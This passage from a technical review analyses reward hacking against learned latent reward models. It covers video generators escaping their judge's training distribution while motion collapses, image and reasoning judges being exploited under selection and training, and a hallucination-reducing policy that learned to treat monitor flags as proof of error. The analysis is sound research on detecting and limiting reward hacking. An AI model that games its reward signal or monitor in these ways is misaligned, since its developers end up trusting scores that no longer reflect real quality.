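Su and colleagues used the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, which is less than a tenth the size of Mi and colleagues' model. Their judge takes features from the eighth block as input, and they trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on VideoDPO, a dataset of preference pairs. They then froze the judge and trained the generator to get higher scores from it. In PRFL, Mi and colleagues' judge has its own copy of the transformer blocks, but Su and colleagues' judge uses the generator's blocks, so freezing it freezes only its last layers. This difference may be important.

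Without an anchor, the generator's score rose to about 0.95, near the maximum of 1, within roughly 20 updates, while its videos deteriorated. They had begun to blur by step 15, showed a grid-like pattern by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

With the flow-matching anchor, the failure was slower and harder to see in any one video. Su and colleagues measured this run at three points:

| | Before training | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
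|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Motion score | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 97.04 | 97.59 |
| Judge's mean score, 256 real latents | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Judge's mean score, 256 generated latents | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Spread of generated features relative to real | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

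A motion score of 68.06 on 72 videos means that 49 of them moved, and 27.78 means that 20 did. Subject consistency went up over the same period, but this isn't necessarily progress, since a still image is perfectly consistent. Someone who looked only at subject consistency and the reward would have concluded that training was going well.

Before training started, the judge already rated generated latents above real ones, 0.666 against 0.551. Training then doubled the gap. Scores for generated latents rose, while scores for real latents hardly moved. The last row of the table measures how tightly the generated latents cluster, using the distance from each sample to its ten nearest neighbours in the judge's feature space. Generated samples began slightly more spread out than real ones and ended noticeably more tightly clustered.

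In a larger sample of real and generated latents, from a run against a fixed judge, only 1.3% of each point's nearest neighbours came from the other group. If the two groups were equally large and thoroughly mixed, the figure would be about half. The generated points lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, in a region where the judge had received no labels. Su and colleagues call this distributional escape. It is the same kind of off-manifold state as in the two-coordinate example, but here the policy actually reached it. Real and generated videos can differ from the outset without harm, so the separation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. It is serious here because it comes with high scores and a loss of motion.

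The paper's results are not always consistent. A separate comparison of training methods lists a fixed judge at step 500 with a motion score of 67.06 and imaging quality of 60.01. In that run the picture deteriorated and motion held up, the reverse of the pattern in the table. A plot of the anchored run's reward also shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, although the checkpoints show a steady rise. The fixed judge did not help in any version of the results, but it is uncertain which aspect of quality fails first, and how fast.

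Which layer the judge reads made a large difference. Su and colleagues built four judges on different blocks and counted the generator updates until the motion score fell below 30:

| Block | Updates before motion fell below 30 | Correlation of score with imaging quality | Accuracy on held-out preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
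| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

Block 8 was best on every measure. Among the other three, held-out accuracy, which developers usually use to choose a reward model, does not predict how long each lasted. Block 16 was more accurate than block 4 but failed 130 updates sooner. The correlation between score and imaging quality, which Su and colleagues measured on generated videos, correctly ranks all four by how long they lasted. Four reward models are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a reward model's behaviour on the policy's own output would be more informative than its behaviour on a fixed test set. This correlation is also easy to measure in an audit.

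These results partly reconcile the two papers. PRFL stopped at around 800 updates, used a far larger generator, and kept the judge's blocks separate. In the anchored run on the small model, block 8 lasted for 850 updates by a lenient criterion, but motion had dropped well before that, so the stopping point can't fully explain the difference between the papers. Model size, shared blocks and training data may also contribute, but nobody has compared the two set-ups while changing one thing at a time.

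### Why it goes so fast

Gao and colleagues had to move language models some distance from their starting point before the true score began to fall. With Su and colleagues' unanchored generator, the decline began after about 15 updates. Su and colleagues attribute the speed to the continuous input, the missing decoder and the short gradient path.

Continuity matters because training can spread a change over the whole latent. If a latent has a million coordinates and the score responds to each with a slope of only 0.001, then moving every coordinate by 0.001 in the favourable direction raises the score by 1, even though the change in each coordinate is negligible.

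A reward model that scores decoded frames can respond only to what the decoder renders, so a pattern in the latent that leaves no trace in the picture can't affect the score. When the reward model scores latents directly, such patterns count as much as visible ones. Liu and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, that a latent reward model may overlook artifacts that are obvious in the pixels. The gradient path is also short, so little of the signal is lost or distorted before it reaches the generator's weights.

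These explanations are plausible, but Su and colleagues did not test them separately. The closest test used images. Liu and colleagues trained one generator twice with identical settings for 150 updates, once against their latent judge and once against HPSv3, which scores decoded pictures. The latent judge's score rose faster in the first run, and so did the score from PickScore, a separate quality model not used in training. A direct path from judge to generator seems to speed up whatever changes the judge's gradient produces, and early in training much of that is real improvement.

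### Refitting the judge as the generator changes

If the judge fails because the generator's samples no longer resemble the judge's training data, the obvious fix is to train the judge on new samples. Su and colleagues do this in CORE. In each iteration, the judge trains for ten steps on fresh samples from the current generator, and then the generator trains for one step against the updated judge.

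But nobody has rated the fresh samples. Earlier schemes for language models collected new human preferences or retrained the judge in a few large rounds, which is too slow if the escape takes only a few hundred updates. CORE instead assumes that a generated video is worse than a preferred "real" video for the same prompt, where "real" means it came from the preference dataset. This requires no new human ratings, but a judge trained only to separate real from generated videos can rely on any trace of the generator, including ones no viewer would care about. The generator then learns to make its videos look real to the judge instead of making them better.

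So CORE adds a third group, real videos with poor motion or other defects. Write ℓ for the judge's raw score, before σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For a good real video, a poor real video and a generated one, all at the same noise level, the loss is

−log σ( ℓ(good) − ℓ(generated) ) − 0.5·log σ( ℓ(good) − ℓ(poor) ).

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. Neither of the two videos in the second term comes from the generator, so the reward model can't reduce that loss by learning to recognize generated videos. The second term also still provides a signal about quality once the generator's output is hard to tell from real footage.

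Refitting the judge did not by itself keep the motion score from collapsing. Su and colleagues ran a version with the regularly updated judge in which the generator aimed for a fixed score of 0.9. The first 200 steps trained only the judge. A hundred steps later, the motion score had risen from 68.06 to 89.67, better than any other result in the paper. By step 400 it had fallen to 77.78, and by step 750 to 19.44, or 14 moving videos out of 72. With a higher learning rate, it fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 16.67 at step 450. Smoothness and consistency improved as the motion score fell.

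The judge in these runs was never more than one generator update out of date, so stale data can't be the reason. The target score of 0.9 is a better explanation. A refitted judge can barely separate real from generated latents and gives both about 0.55, so the generator never reaches the target. The reward therefore keeps changing the generator at every step, long after the generator has learned all it can from it.

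CORE replaces the fixed target with a relative one. The generator's reward loss is

max( 0, ℓ(real) − ℓ(generated) ),

where training treats the real video's score as a constant. If the real video scores 0.2 and the generated one −0.1, the loss is 0.3. As soon as the generated video also reaches 0.2, the loss and its gradient are zero. This happened on 44% of generator steps, and the average reward loss was 0.04 instead of 0.33. In a comparison from a common starting point, the motion score after 100 steps was 69.4 with the relative target and 56.9 with the fixed one.

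Matching a score doesn't guarantee matching quality, particularly when the judge discriminates so weakly. CORE therefore has a feature anchor as well, a penalty of

1 − exp( −‖z(generated) − z(real)‖² / 2s² ),

where z is the vector the judge computes just before its score and s sets the scale. The penalty is zero when the two vectors coincide and approaches one as they move apart. It added another 12 to 15 points of motion. Part of the reason is rather mundane. The penalty compares each generated video with the real one for the same prompt, and the generator picks up that video's camera and object movement.

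### How much the repair achieved

On VBench, CORE raised the total score from 83.96 to 84.92, the highest of the methods compared. On VBench-2.0, a harder successor, the total rose from 56.3 to 58.03 and the controllability score from 33.8 to 38.29. The physics score rose by one point but stayed below that of the best alternative. The training run took about two hours on four graphics processors. Afterward, the judge scored real and generated latents about equally, whereas the fixed judge had scored the generated ones far higher. The scores are close partly by design, because the reward stops changing the generator once they match.

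The main drawback was lower subject consistency, which fell from 96.35 to 92.89. To find out why, Su and colleagues split the videos into static and moving ones. Consistency was unchanged among static videos but dropped from 0.95 to 0.90 among moving ones. The number of moving videos also rose, from about 50 to 60 out of 72. Some of the loss therefore comes from added motion, which lowers the resemblance between frames, but the moving videos did become less consistent. Imaging quality also fell among static videos, from 70.4 to 66.2, apparently because the generator drifted towards the look of the low-resolution real videos used as preferred examples, including their flaws.

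The size of CORE's improvement depends on which figures one uses. In the main comparison, CORE averages 84.05 over six quality measures, against 81.38 for the pretrained model. The appendix lists two runs of the full method at the same step, with lower values on every measure, which average 81.0 and 81.4. By those figures, the method improves motion but loses about as much on the other measures. The version with refitting alone averaged 83.60 at step 300, before it collapsed. Stopping it there would have looked nearly as good as CORE's best figure, provided someone was measuring motion independently and knew when to stop.

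It is also unclear whether CORE would hold up over longer training. Its last reported checkpoint is step 600, and the first 300 steps were a warm-up that trained only the judge, so the generator had at most 300 updates. The slower of the two failed versions still had a motion score of 77.78 at step 400, and its collapse appears at the next checkpoint, step 750. The relative target gives a good reason to expect CORE to last longer, but a run of several thousand updates would be needed to show it. Su and colleagues also list the single small model and the limited data as weaknesses.

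### Ensembles and uncertainty

Instead of collecting new data, developers can use a judge that signals when its score is unreliable. *VELR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses an ensemble of latent reward models for this. In the earlier two-coordinate example, three probes that fit the data equally well gave the off-manifold state (0, 4) scores of 0, 2 and 4. Their disagreement shows that the score is unreliable, and a cautious rule, such as taking the lowest score, removes the incentive to reach that state. But if all three probes had learned the same flawed weights, each would have given a score of 2, and the ensemble would not have detected the error. Ensemble members trained on the same data with the same architecture may well make the same errors, as Berger and colleagues found with world models.

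*VELR* covers three video generators and reports results comparable to standard reward training. Its abstract says the ensemble mitigates reward hacking but doesn't give the number of updates, so it is unclear whether the ensemble would still do so under long optimization. The latent models substitute for a large video reward model, so even a perfect ensemble would detect only where their predictions are uncertain and would reproduce the large model's mistakes.

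DiNa-LRM, Liu and colleagues' judge for still images and also an ICML 2026 paper, ties uncertainty to the noise level. It gives each score a variance of 2t² + 0.01, and the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is

Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(2·(2t² + 0.01)) ),

where r is the judge's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 0.5 at t = 0.2 implies a probability of 88%. At t = 0.8, where noise hides most of the image, the same lead implies 62%. This keeps the judge from learning too much from latents that show almost nothing, and it raised average accuracy on the four image benchmarks from 70.7% to 71.5%.

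The variance offers little protection against exploitation, and Liu and colleagues did not design it for that. Every latent at a given noise level gets the same variance, so it cannot distinguish a normal latent from a bizarre one. The variance also plays no part in training the generator, when the reward model returns only a score, at a fixed noise level of 0.4.

DiNa-LRM failed when it was tested in longer training runs. Over the first 150 updates of training by backpropagation through the reward model, the reward and the held-out PickScore rose together. Liu and colleagues also trained a generator with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses the reward model's score but not its gradients. The early gains were real there too, but in longer runs PickScore stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and drifting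 towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism.

Those pictures are not broken the way Su and colleagues' videos were. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the judge gives higher scores to images with people in them, and training exaggerated that bias. With no gradient through the judge, the generator can find only what it happens to sample, which may be why a person can recognize the errors it found. The comparison is loose because the models, media and judges all differ, but it fits the expectation that a detached score slows exploitation without preventing it.

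Li and colleagues independently reproduced the problem, this time with gradients through the judge. In their run, DiNa-LRM's reward kept rising after the score from HPSv3, which they used as an outside check, had begun to fall. Their own judge, SURE, learns from ordinary preference pairs to predict a variance for each latent. Training lowers the predicted variance when the judge ranks a pair correctly and raises it when the ranking is wrong. Samples with low variance then count for more during generator training. If two latents at the same step have variances of 0.25 and 1, their reliabilities (one over the square root of the variance) are 2 and 1, and the first gets extra weight because its reliability is above the average of 1.5.

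With SURE, the reward and the outside score tracked each other for longer and reached higher values. It is less clear how far the predicted variance can be trusted. It identified wrongly ranked pairs with an AUROC of 0.69, but those pairs came from the judge's training data. An exploited latent is by definition unlike those pairs, and nothing in the training makes the variance large for it. Li and colleagues list calibration on shifted data as future work.

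The standard safeguards also seem only to delay reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report such a delay from flow-matching anchors, KL penalties and limits on the size of each update. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty at equal reward and found similar exploitation in both, so the penalty mostly changed how long the exploitation took to appear. Adding a second reward with different weaknesses helped more in that work. A generator trained only to include the requested objects did so at the expense of the rest of the picture, and adding a model of human preference restored richer scenes and more natural compositions.

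## Scoring the hidden reasoning steps of a language model

Most language models that reason write out intermediate steps before the answer, and a person or an ordinary reward model can read those steps. In latent reasoning, the model does the intermediate work in hidden vectors and writes only the answer. Rewarding the reasoning itself then requires scoring latent states, as with the video generators. This is easier than with video in one respect, because a program can often check whether the answer is right.

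### Reasoning in 32 passes

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind, Huginn-3.5B, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers turn the text into a set of vectors e. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly on a state s, which starts as random noise:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

The last two layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. By default the four-layer block runs 32 times, so a model with eight layers reaches an effective depth of 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132. Each token of the answer gets its own 32 passes, and the model writes no text between them. Because the starting state is random, the same question can lead to different states and different answers, so a judge can have several candidates to choose from.

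Researchers disagree about whether these passes amount to reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, a 2025 analysis of Huginn's hidden states on arithmetic, found little evidence that they do. It also reports that extra passes improved results only marginally on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some decoded states do look like intermediate results. When Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, gave Huginn the problem (8 − 2) + 2, the most likely token at passes 32, 48 and 64 was 6, the result of 8 − 2, and the correct answer, 8, never ranked above third. A judge can work whether or not the passes amount to reasoning, as long as the states behind right answers differ from those behind wrong ones.

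### A judge trained on right and wrong answers

Du and colleagues trained a classifier to detect that difference. They ran Huginn five times on each training question, or 50 times for the small programming dataset MBPP, and saved the states from all 32 passes. They labelled each sequence of states, or trajectory, by whether its answer was correct. The classifier, a two-layer transformer, learned to predict the label from the trajectory, and its output serves as the reward. The method doesn't change Huginn's weights. At test time, Huginn produces 20 trajectories for a question, and the classifier's scores determine which answer to keep.

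| Dataset | Judge's AUROC | Huginn alone | Majority vote | Selection by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.987 | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.884 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 0.807 | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.671 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |

The judge is nearly perfect on SVAMP, but selecting answers with it gains only two points there. AUROC compares trajectories from different questions, while selection requires comparing trajectories for the same question. On SVAMP's 1,000 test questions, Huginn's sampled answers were all wrong for 454, all right for 486 and mixed for 60. A judge that only identified which questions Huginn can solve would have an AUROC of about 0.998 but would be useless for selection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a smaller effect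 of this kind for a judge of software patches, whose AUROC was 0.79 across tasks and 0.75 within them.

Du and colleagues' judge can do more than recognize easy questions. Based on its accuracy on SVAMP, Huginn would get about 31 of the 60 mixed questions right unaided and about 52 with the judge. But the judge averages the states over all tokens of the written answer, so its input includes states from after the model has begun to commit to an answer, not just the reasoning before that. When Du and colleagues used only the first ten tokens, AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.884 to 0.742.

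The method also works on ordinary language models if the judge treats successive layers as steps. Because these models have no random starting state, Du and colleagues varied the trajectories by putting a different worked example in each prompt. The method raised Llama-2-13B's score on GSM8K from 30.6% to 53.4%, compared with 41.7% for majority voting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised Qwen-3-4B's score from 34.7% to 49.0%, compared with 36.8% for majority voting.

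Judges trained on one dataset also helped on others. A judge trained only on CommonsenseQA improved Huginn's choices on all three mathematics datasets (the third is GSM-Symbolic, a harder variant of GSM8K), and a single judge trained on all the data did about as well as the specialized ones. The judges may partly be detecting a general sign of confidence. In Du and colleagues' plots, the states behind right answers tend to converge on similar paths, while those behind wrong answers scatter. Convergence would be useful for selecting answers but risky as a training target, because a policy might learn to converge without being right.

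### What the guarantee covers

The selection rule, Latent Thinking Optimization, draws one of the 20 candidates at random and accepts it with probability

exp( (r − r_max) / β ),

where r is the candidate's score, r_max is the highest score among the candidates, and β sets how cautious the rule is. It repeats until it accepts one. If the best candidate scores 0.9 and another scores 0.8, the second is accepted 37% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost never at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-N, and Du and colleagues warn that it may then exploit the judge's errors.

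They also prove a guarantee. Let a perfect judge give every right trajectory a score of 1 and every wrong one a score of 0. If the real judge's score is within ε of the perfect judge's on every sampled trajectory, then the expected accuracy with the real judge differs from that with the perfect one by at most

√(4ε/β).

At β = 0.1, the largest value tested, the guarantee limits the loss to 20 percentage points if ε is 0.001. If ε is 0.025, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. In general, the guarantee provides no protection once ε reaches β/4.

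This condition is very strict because ε is the judge's largest error on the question, not its average error. If the judge ranks even one wrong trajectory above a right one, at least one of the two scores must be off by 0.5 or more. For the guarantee to be meaningful at β = 0.1, every right trajectory has to score above 0.975 and every wrong one below 0.025. Du and colleagues argue that a high AUROC implies a small ε, but AUROC averages over pairs and does not limit the largest error.

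When the judge is wrong, selection can do worse than picking at random. Suppose a question has one right trajectory, which scores 0.6, and one wrong one, which scores 0.9. At β = 0.1, the rule picks the wrong trajectory 95% of the time, compared with 50% for random picking. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the case for the method depends on the measured gains.

### More candidates, more of the judge's errors

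Suppose that a judge sorts a model's trajectories into three groups:

- Half get a low score, and 20% of these are right.
- 49% get a high score, and 80% of these are right.
- 1% get the very highest score, but only 20% of these are right, because they contain a pattern that fools the judge.

If the system draws N trajectories and keeps one with the highest score, it ends up in the top group unless all N draws miss it, which has probability 0.99ᴺ. Iyengar gives the general formula for accuracy under this kind of selection. For this judge it reduces to

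accuracy = 0.2 + 0.6·0.99ᴺ − 0.6·0.5ᴺ.

| N | Chance that the choice comes from the top group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 6 | 6% | 76% |
| 20 | 18% | 69% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |
| 500 | 99% | 20% |

At first, extra draws help because they make it less likely that every candidate is in the low group. After six draws that risk is almost gone, and more draws mainly find the judge's rare mistakes. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of top-group answers that are right, however good the judge is outside that group.

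This judge has an AUROC of 0.788, close to that of Du and colleagues' judge on MBPP. Moving the misleading 1% into the middle group would raise the AUROC only to 0.794 but the accuracy at large N from 20% to 79%. A test over all trajectories is therefore a poor measure of how well the judge scores the few that selection will favour.

The published experiments with latent judges don't show such a decline. Du and colleagues tried up to 20 candidates, and accuracy rose throughout. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a second latent judge, LatentRM, on three arithmetic datasets. When LatentRM chose from eight candidates produced by a small latent reasoning model, it got 35.4% of GSM8K questions right, against 33.6% for majority voting and 28.9% for an untrained judge. These experiments may have tried too few candidates to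 reveal a rare error. Limits do appear with judges of finished answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates that if wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts for one Llama model on Python problems with imperfect tests is three or fewer, even when computation is free.

### From selection to training

Best-of-N selection applies limited optimization pressure because it can only choose a trajectory that appears among the N samples. This makes any trajectory at most N times as likely as before. When N is 20, a trajectory that Huginn produces once in a million attempts will be chosen at most 20 times in a million. The candidates also come from the same model that supplied the judge's training data, so most of them resemble that data.

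Training has no such cap, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. If each update doubled the probability of a trajectory, 20 updates would make it about a million times as likely. This can happen even with a detached score, and an attached score can also push the policy to off-manifold states that sampling would almost never reach. The good results from selection therefore don't carry over to training.

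In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) trained a policy against a judge of latent thoughts. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model takes six latent steps before answering. At each step, it feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Using responses to 20,000 questions, they fitted a linear layer to predict from these vectors whether the answer would be correct. They then trained the policy on 10,000 other questions to raise this prediction, using it as an attached score.

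With the probe's weights fixed, the policy's loss fell steadily, so the predicted reward rose, but accuracy did not improve. Özeren and Assenmacher give two reasons: the probe became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy exploited the fixed reward. They also tried refitting the probe after each policy update, using whether the new answers were actually correct. The policy's and probe's losses then fluctuated, and accuracy again stayed flat. On GSM8K, the model solved 30.1% of questions within four attempts, compared with 29.9% before training.

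Exploitation would produce a rising score with flat accuracy, but the experiment can't establish that it happened. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answer correctness, which never scores the latent steps, didn't help this model on GSM8K either (24.1% within four attempts), so the model may just be hard to improve. Özeren and Assenmacher also didn't check whether the latent vectors had left the region of the probe's training data. The run was also short, with about 39 updates (10,000 questions in batches of 256), whereas the slower failures in video generators took hundreds. Training a policy against a latent-thought classifier for that long appears to be untested. Both Du and colleagues and You and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with their judges to future work.

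### Valuing a thought by its answers

Some training methods avoid using a learned judge of latent states. *Silence the Judge* (2026) computes the reward from the geometry of the latent space, assuming that sound reasoning paths converge there. Training models of up to 4 billion parameters this way was twice as fast as using a language model as the judge. But the reward still depends on latent states, so a policy could in principle earn it by making its attempts more alike. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a method that decodes the latent steps into readable text and rewards both that text and the final answer. People can then read what the reward depends on, but the text is informative only to the extent that the decoder translates the latent steps faithfully.

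*Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) values each latent thought by the rewards of the answers it leads to, and doesn't score the latent states themselves. For each question, the policy produces two latent thoughts, each a sequence of vectors that blend the embeddings (input vectors) of many possible tokens. The policy then writes four answers from each thought, with the thought held fixed, and the average reward of those answers is the thought's value. If three of the four answers from one thought are right and one of the four from the other, the values are 0.75 and 0.25. Training makes the first thought more likely and the second less likely. A further loss pulls the policy's latent vectors towards the vectors it has already produced in the more successful thoughts.

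You et al. label the training data for LatentRM in much the same way. They complete a partial trajectory several times, count the correct answers, and fit a network to those counts. Zhao et al. instead repeat the measurement with the current policy at every update, so their method has no latent judge that could become outdated or have gaps in its training data for the policy to exploit. The policy can still exploit errors in the program that checks the answers.

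The method improved accuracy modestly. Averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 70.2%, compared with 68.5% for standard reinforcement learning on text and 69.3% for an earlier latent method. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 75.3%, compared with 68.5% and 74.1% for the same two alternatives. On GSM8K, writing four answers per thought instead of one raised the smaller model's best accuracy from 82.3% to 84.5%, and increasing the number to eight added almost nothing.

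This method requires writing extra answers, and its rankings of the thoughts are noisy. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between thoughts' scores by the spread of those scores, so when there are only two thoughts, the better one gets the same credit however small its lead. A wrong ranking therefore affects training as strongly as a correct one, but in the wrong direction. They checked the rankings against 32 further answers per thought. Rankings based on four answers per thought were wrong 31.5% of the time before training and 44.5% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The later errors mattered little because the thoughts had become almost equally good. Choosing the top-ranked of four thoughts gave accuracy only 2.7 percentage points below that of the best one.

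## Hallucination probes read from a frozen copy

Özeren and Assenmacher's probe reward rose, but the model did not become more accurate. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire had more success using a probe reward to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and report 58% fewer hallucinations. That figure depends on also using probes to monitor the finished policy, and more than half of the reduction appears without any training.

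### How a false claim becomes a reward

Prasad and colleagues began with about 21,000 prompts that call for long, fact-filled answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemma wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then listed the checkable claims in every answer and used web search to check each one twice. Claims with conflicting verdicts were labelled "insufficient information". Of nearly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported (counted as hallucinations) and 12% were undecided. The average answer contained 65 claims, about 15 of them unsupported.

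Two probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. One marks which tokens form a single claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers. It was also well calibrated, so roughly 70% of the claims it rated at 0.7 were false. Both probes are small attention networks rather than linear probes, because the truth of a phrase depends on the words around it.

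When the second probe's estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation, which Prasad and colleagues call an intervention. For example, after an answer credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, the trained policy added that he had won seven.

When shown 1.14 million of its own false claims, untrained Gemma maintained 39% of them. Gemini graded only 15% of its corrections as successful, compared with 69% of its retractions, which are easier because they don't require the right answer. Two more probes supply the reward. One was trained to predict Gemini's grades for corrections, the other for retractions. During training, the frozen copy processes each intervention, and the matching probe uses the copy's activations to compute p, the probability that the intervention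 succeeded.

The frozen copy also judges the text in the ordinary way, by answering questions about it. An illegible or overlong intervention earns −0.2. One that is vague, or that mentions the grading set-up, earns 0, as does one whose text doesn't match the chosen action. Interventions that pass these checks earn

reward for a correction = p,

reward for a retraction = 0.65·(p − λ),

where the training program first limits p, or p − λ, to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. If a correction replaces a specific claim with something less specific, its reward can't exceed 0.65.

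The number λ stops the policy from retracting everything. It starts at zero, and after each batch it changes by 0.2 times the difference between the share of interventions that were retractions and a target of 40%. If the share is 90%, λ rises by 0.1. A retraction with p = 0.8 then earns 0.455 instead of 0.52, while a correction with the same p still earns up to 0.8.

Training lasted 360 steps. Each step sampled 32 interventions for each of 1,024 flagged claims, or 32,768 in total, and made those that scored above the average for their claim more likely. The whole run used about 11.8 million interventions. A KL penalty kept the policy near a reference model, but Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not limit how far it could move in total.

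The probes made this affordable. By the paper's estimate, rewarding the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, while the probe rewards took $3,818 of computing time, about one ninetieth as much. In Goodfire's announcement, Prasad and colleagues estimate that the full training run cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini. The dollar figures don't agree, but the ratios are similar. Both comparisons leave out the cost of the labels used to train the two reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 interventions for this, which would cost about $23,000 at the same fee. Including that cost, the saving on a first run is closer to thirteenfold, though later runs can reuse the probes.

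### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the policy on 999 new prompts, with three random seeds. In the main test, the probes monitor the answer as the policy writes it. When they flag a claim, the policy generates 32 interventions. The system selects the most common action among them, and the reward probe picks the best intervention with that action. The system inserts that intervention into the answer, and the policy continues writing from there.

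The score is a net count. It takes the false claims in the answer, subtracts those that an intervention repaired, and adds the true claims that an intervention wrongly challenged. The paper's full results give these averages per answer:

| | False claims written | Repaired | True claims wrongly challenged | Net | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no insertions | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
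| Untrained, with insertions | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, no insertions | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained, with insertions | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

The 58% reduction has three parts. Training lowered the number of false claims in ordinary answers from 17.5 to 15.8, or 10%. Inserting interventions lowered it further to 9.6, another 35% of the original number. Prasad and colleagues call this second part the in-context reduction. The remaining 13% comes from repairs, minus the wrongly challenged claims.

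Someone who used the trained model without the probes would benefit only from the 10%. This is a real change in behaviour, and slightly surprising, because the reward applied only to the interventions, not to the original answers. Learning to question claims after writing them seems to have made the policy a little less likely to write them.

Training contributes less to the in-context part. When the system inserted untrained Gemma's own interventions, most of which failed, the number of false claims written still fell by about a quarter. An early correction can prevent later claims that would have built on the error, and a few admissions of doubt in the answer may also prompt the model to be more careful. The untrained model therefore achieved a 31% reduction with the same monitoring. It had only one attempt per flagged claim, but the trained policy still achieved a 57% reduction when limited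 to one attempt, so training added about 26 percentage points.

The effect of training is clearest when the interventions are graded but left out of the answer. In that test, the net reduction was about 6% before training and 31% afterwards.

Simpler uses of the same labels did worse. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the interventions used to train the reward probes. With insertions, this gave a 39% reduction in a single run, but ordinary answers contained as many false claims as before. In an earlier version of the project, they also trained a policy on Gemma's written grades. That policy hallucinated more than the original model, apparently because the grades barely separated good interventions from bad ones. They did not repeat this run with the final method, so it isn't a clean comparison.

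A more direct comparison, made without training, found that Gemma's activations were much more informative about the quality of its text than its written grades were. Untrained Gemma properly repaired 17% of the false claims that the probes caught. Selecting from 256 attempts using the reward probes raised this to 34%, while selecting from the same attempts using Gemma's written grades raised it to 22%. The results with the probes improved at every increase in the number of attempts, with no sign of the downturn that selection causes when a judge has rare but large errors.

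### Looking for shortcuts

A policy can lower its count of false claims by making fewer claims, without becoming more reliable. Ordinary answers averaged 63.6 claims before training and 63.4 after. With insertions, the average fell to 59.1. That drop is too small to explain the result, since the share of claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%.

Gemini sorted claims into supported, unsupported and undecided, but the published results include only the number of unsupported claims and the total. They therefore don't rule out that the policy learned to replace some false claims with ones that a web search can't settle, which would improve its score as much as replacing them with true ones. Reporting the number of supported claims before and after training would show whether this happened.

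Other abilities changed little. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The mathematics score is weak evidence, because untrained Gemma got 23.3 on the MATH benchmark here while Google reports 83.8, so the scoring probably marked many correct answers wrong. Gemini also compared the two models' answers blind and preferred the trained policy's in 508 of 999 pairs, about what chance would give, so training does not appear to have made the writing worse. The criteria included factual accuracy, but the 10% fall in false claims was evidently too small to affect Gemini's preference.

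The policy did learn one shortcut: it treated the monitor's flags as proof of an error. Some flagged claims are true and should be maintained. Untrained Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of these, depending on the seed, but after training the policy almost never did. The shortcut came from the reward rules, not the probes, because maintaining a claim earns 0, while a correction that the probe rates as worthless still earns 0.1 if it is legible and specific.

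This does little harm as long as the monitor is usually right, and 85% of its flags were correct when the system inserted interventions. The score also accounts for the true claims that are damaged, about 0.9 per answer. With a less precise monitor, the same policy would contradict true statements much more often.

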